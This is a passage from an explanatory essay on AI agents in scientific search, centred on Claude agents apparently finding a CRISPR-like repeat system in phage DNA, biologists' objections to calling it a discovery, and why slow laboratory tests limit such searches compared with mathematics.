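The search that came closest to having no fixed goal took place in biology. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic formed a research group with its own laboratory, and in September it announced the group's first finding. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how scientists gave agents running Claude Mythos 5 a single brief, to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents had a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters to search.

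The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions that news reports often describe as 950 agents. One agent carried out each task and a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. They recovered about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

The announced finding came from a detour, which the agent's brief allowed. While reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, the agent noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". No score had prompted it to look for repeats. It immediately checked the pattern by counting the repeats, then compared them with known systems and searched the literature before writing its report.

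The DNA belongs to bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. A partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced copies of a short repeat sit next to the gene for the enzyme. The layout resembles that of CRISPR, a bacterial antiviral defence that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool. Both have a row of repeats, but CRISPR also has nearby genes for cutting DNA, which the new system lacks.

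Anthropic's scientists then ran laboratory tests and found that cells produce a set of distinct short RNAs from the row of repeats. In data that other researchers had published on one virus, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. So the pattern is real. The scientists haven't yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on those RNAs, and nobody knows what the system is for.

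### What biologists disputed

The disagreement was mostly about the word "discovery". The agents had found a pattern around a known type of enzyme, and Anthropic announced it with a reminder of how CRISPR transformed medicine. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) reports that the comparison annoyed some biologists. One replied in a widely shared post that finding clusters of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. The article's opening summary, which Claude wrote, adds that critics pointed to earlier research.

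Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) argues that important tools in biology have often started with somebody noticing something odd, citing CRISPR, which was first noticed as an unusual repeat. That is true, but the example, like Lehman and Stanley's flatworm, is easy to choose in hindsight.

The history of CRISPR also supports the critics. Researchers described the repeats in 1987, but no experiment showed that they protect bacteria from viruses until 2007, and the gene-editing tool followed in 2012. If the new system turns out to be important, most of the work on it is still ahead.

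Still, narrowing 1.9 billion clusters to 19 reports is useful if the other reports are also worth reading, because a biologist can look at 19 candidates in a week. The claim that Claude found an undescribed arrangement of genes seems well supported, but no experiments so far support the hint that it might be comparable to CRISPR in importance.

### Slow, costly and partly informative tests

In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) explain why this kind of search is harder in biology. In mathematics and programming, a system can verify a candidate with very little effort, often as soon as it has produced it. Systems that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have therefore improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and its result only partly answers the question. They add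 that laboratories have confirmed several findings produced by AI systems, but that evidence for the full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is still often anecdotal.

If a laboratory test takes three weeks, a program that needs one second per check can make 1.8 million checks in the same time. AlphaEvolve, which checks candidates by program, can therefore make progress even when nearly all of them fail. A search that gets 17 laboratory results a year depends much more on choosing good candidates before testing, unless it runs many tests in parallel.

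Researchers also still have to judge what a result means when the test is only partly informative. If rows of repeats often produce short RNAs for unrelated reasons, finding the RNAs makes a working system only somewhat more likely. The most likely explanation may still be an uninteresting one, as with AutoDiscovery's surprising results.

Some biological questions have a fairly clean answer. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes how Claude designed small proteins to attach to 15 chosen targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22% and 35% of its designs attached to their target, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic considers typical for the field. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. That is better than in the enzyme case, where the company that announced the finding had also done the tests.

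Laboratory testing still limits the pace of protein design. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that designing a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target, used to take months of computation and screening for each target. Models have cut the design time sharply, but laboratory tests still take weeks. Binding is also only the first of many tests a medicine must pass, and it takes years to establish whether the protein is safe and helps patients.

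### Who chose the question

In all these cases people supplied a good part of the judgement, though at different points.

| Case | Who chose the question | What the check established | What it left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | The user, who also wrote the evaluator | The program earns its score | Whether the score measures what the user wants |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its designers, by choosing coding tests | The agent solves more of the tasks | Whether the tasks represent useful programming |
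| OpenAI's manuscripts | Mathematicians posed the problems and OpenAI selected them | The statement in the Lean code is true | Whether it is the intended statement, and how much it matters |
| Alignment agents | Researchers, by defining ten failures | The measured failures became rarer | Whether the measures cover the behaviour people worry about |
| Enzyme system | Scientists wrote the brief, and agents chose tasks within it | The repeats produce distinct short RNAs | What the system does, and whether it deserves years of work |
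| Protein binders | People, by naming 15 targets | Designs for 14 targets attach | Whether any of them could become a medicine |

The agents in the enzyme search had the most freedom to decide what to look at, and their result is the least settled. This is partly because biological experiments are slow, but the freedom contributes too. The 15 protein targets came with a test that everyone had agreed on in advance, whereas when an agent finds strange repeats, somebody has to invent a test for what they do.

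Checking results would be less of a problem for an unguided search in mathematics. If a program made up its own conjectures, Lean could check the proofs exactly as it checks proofs of famous ones, with no wait for a laboratory. Finding readers would be harder. OpenAI's 372 sets of results already had an audience because people had been stuck on those problems, but theorems that a program devised itself would not have one waiting.
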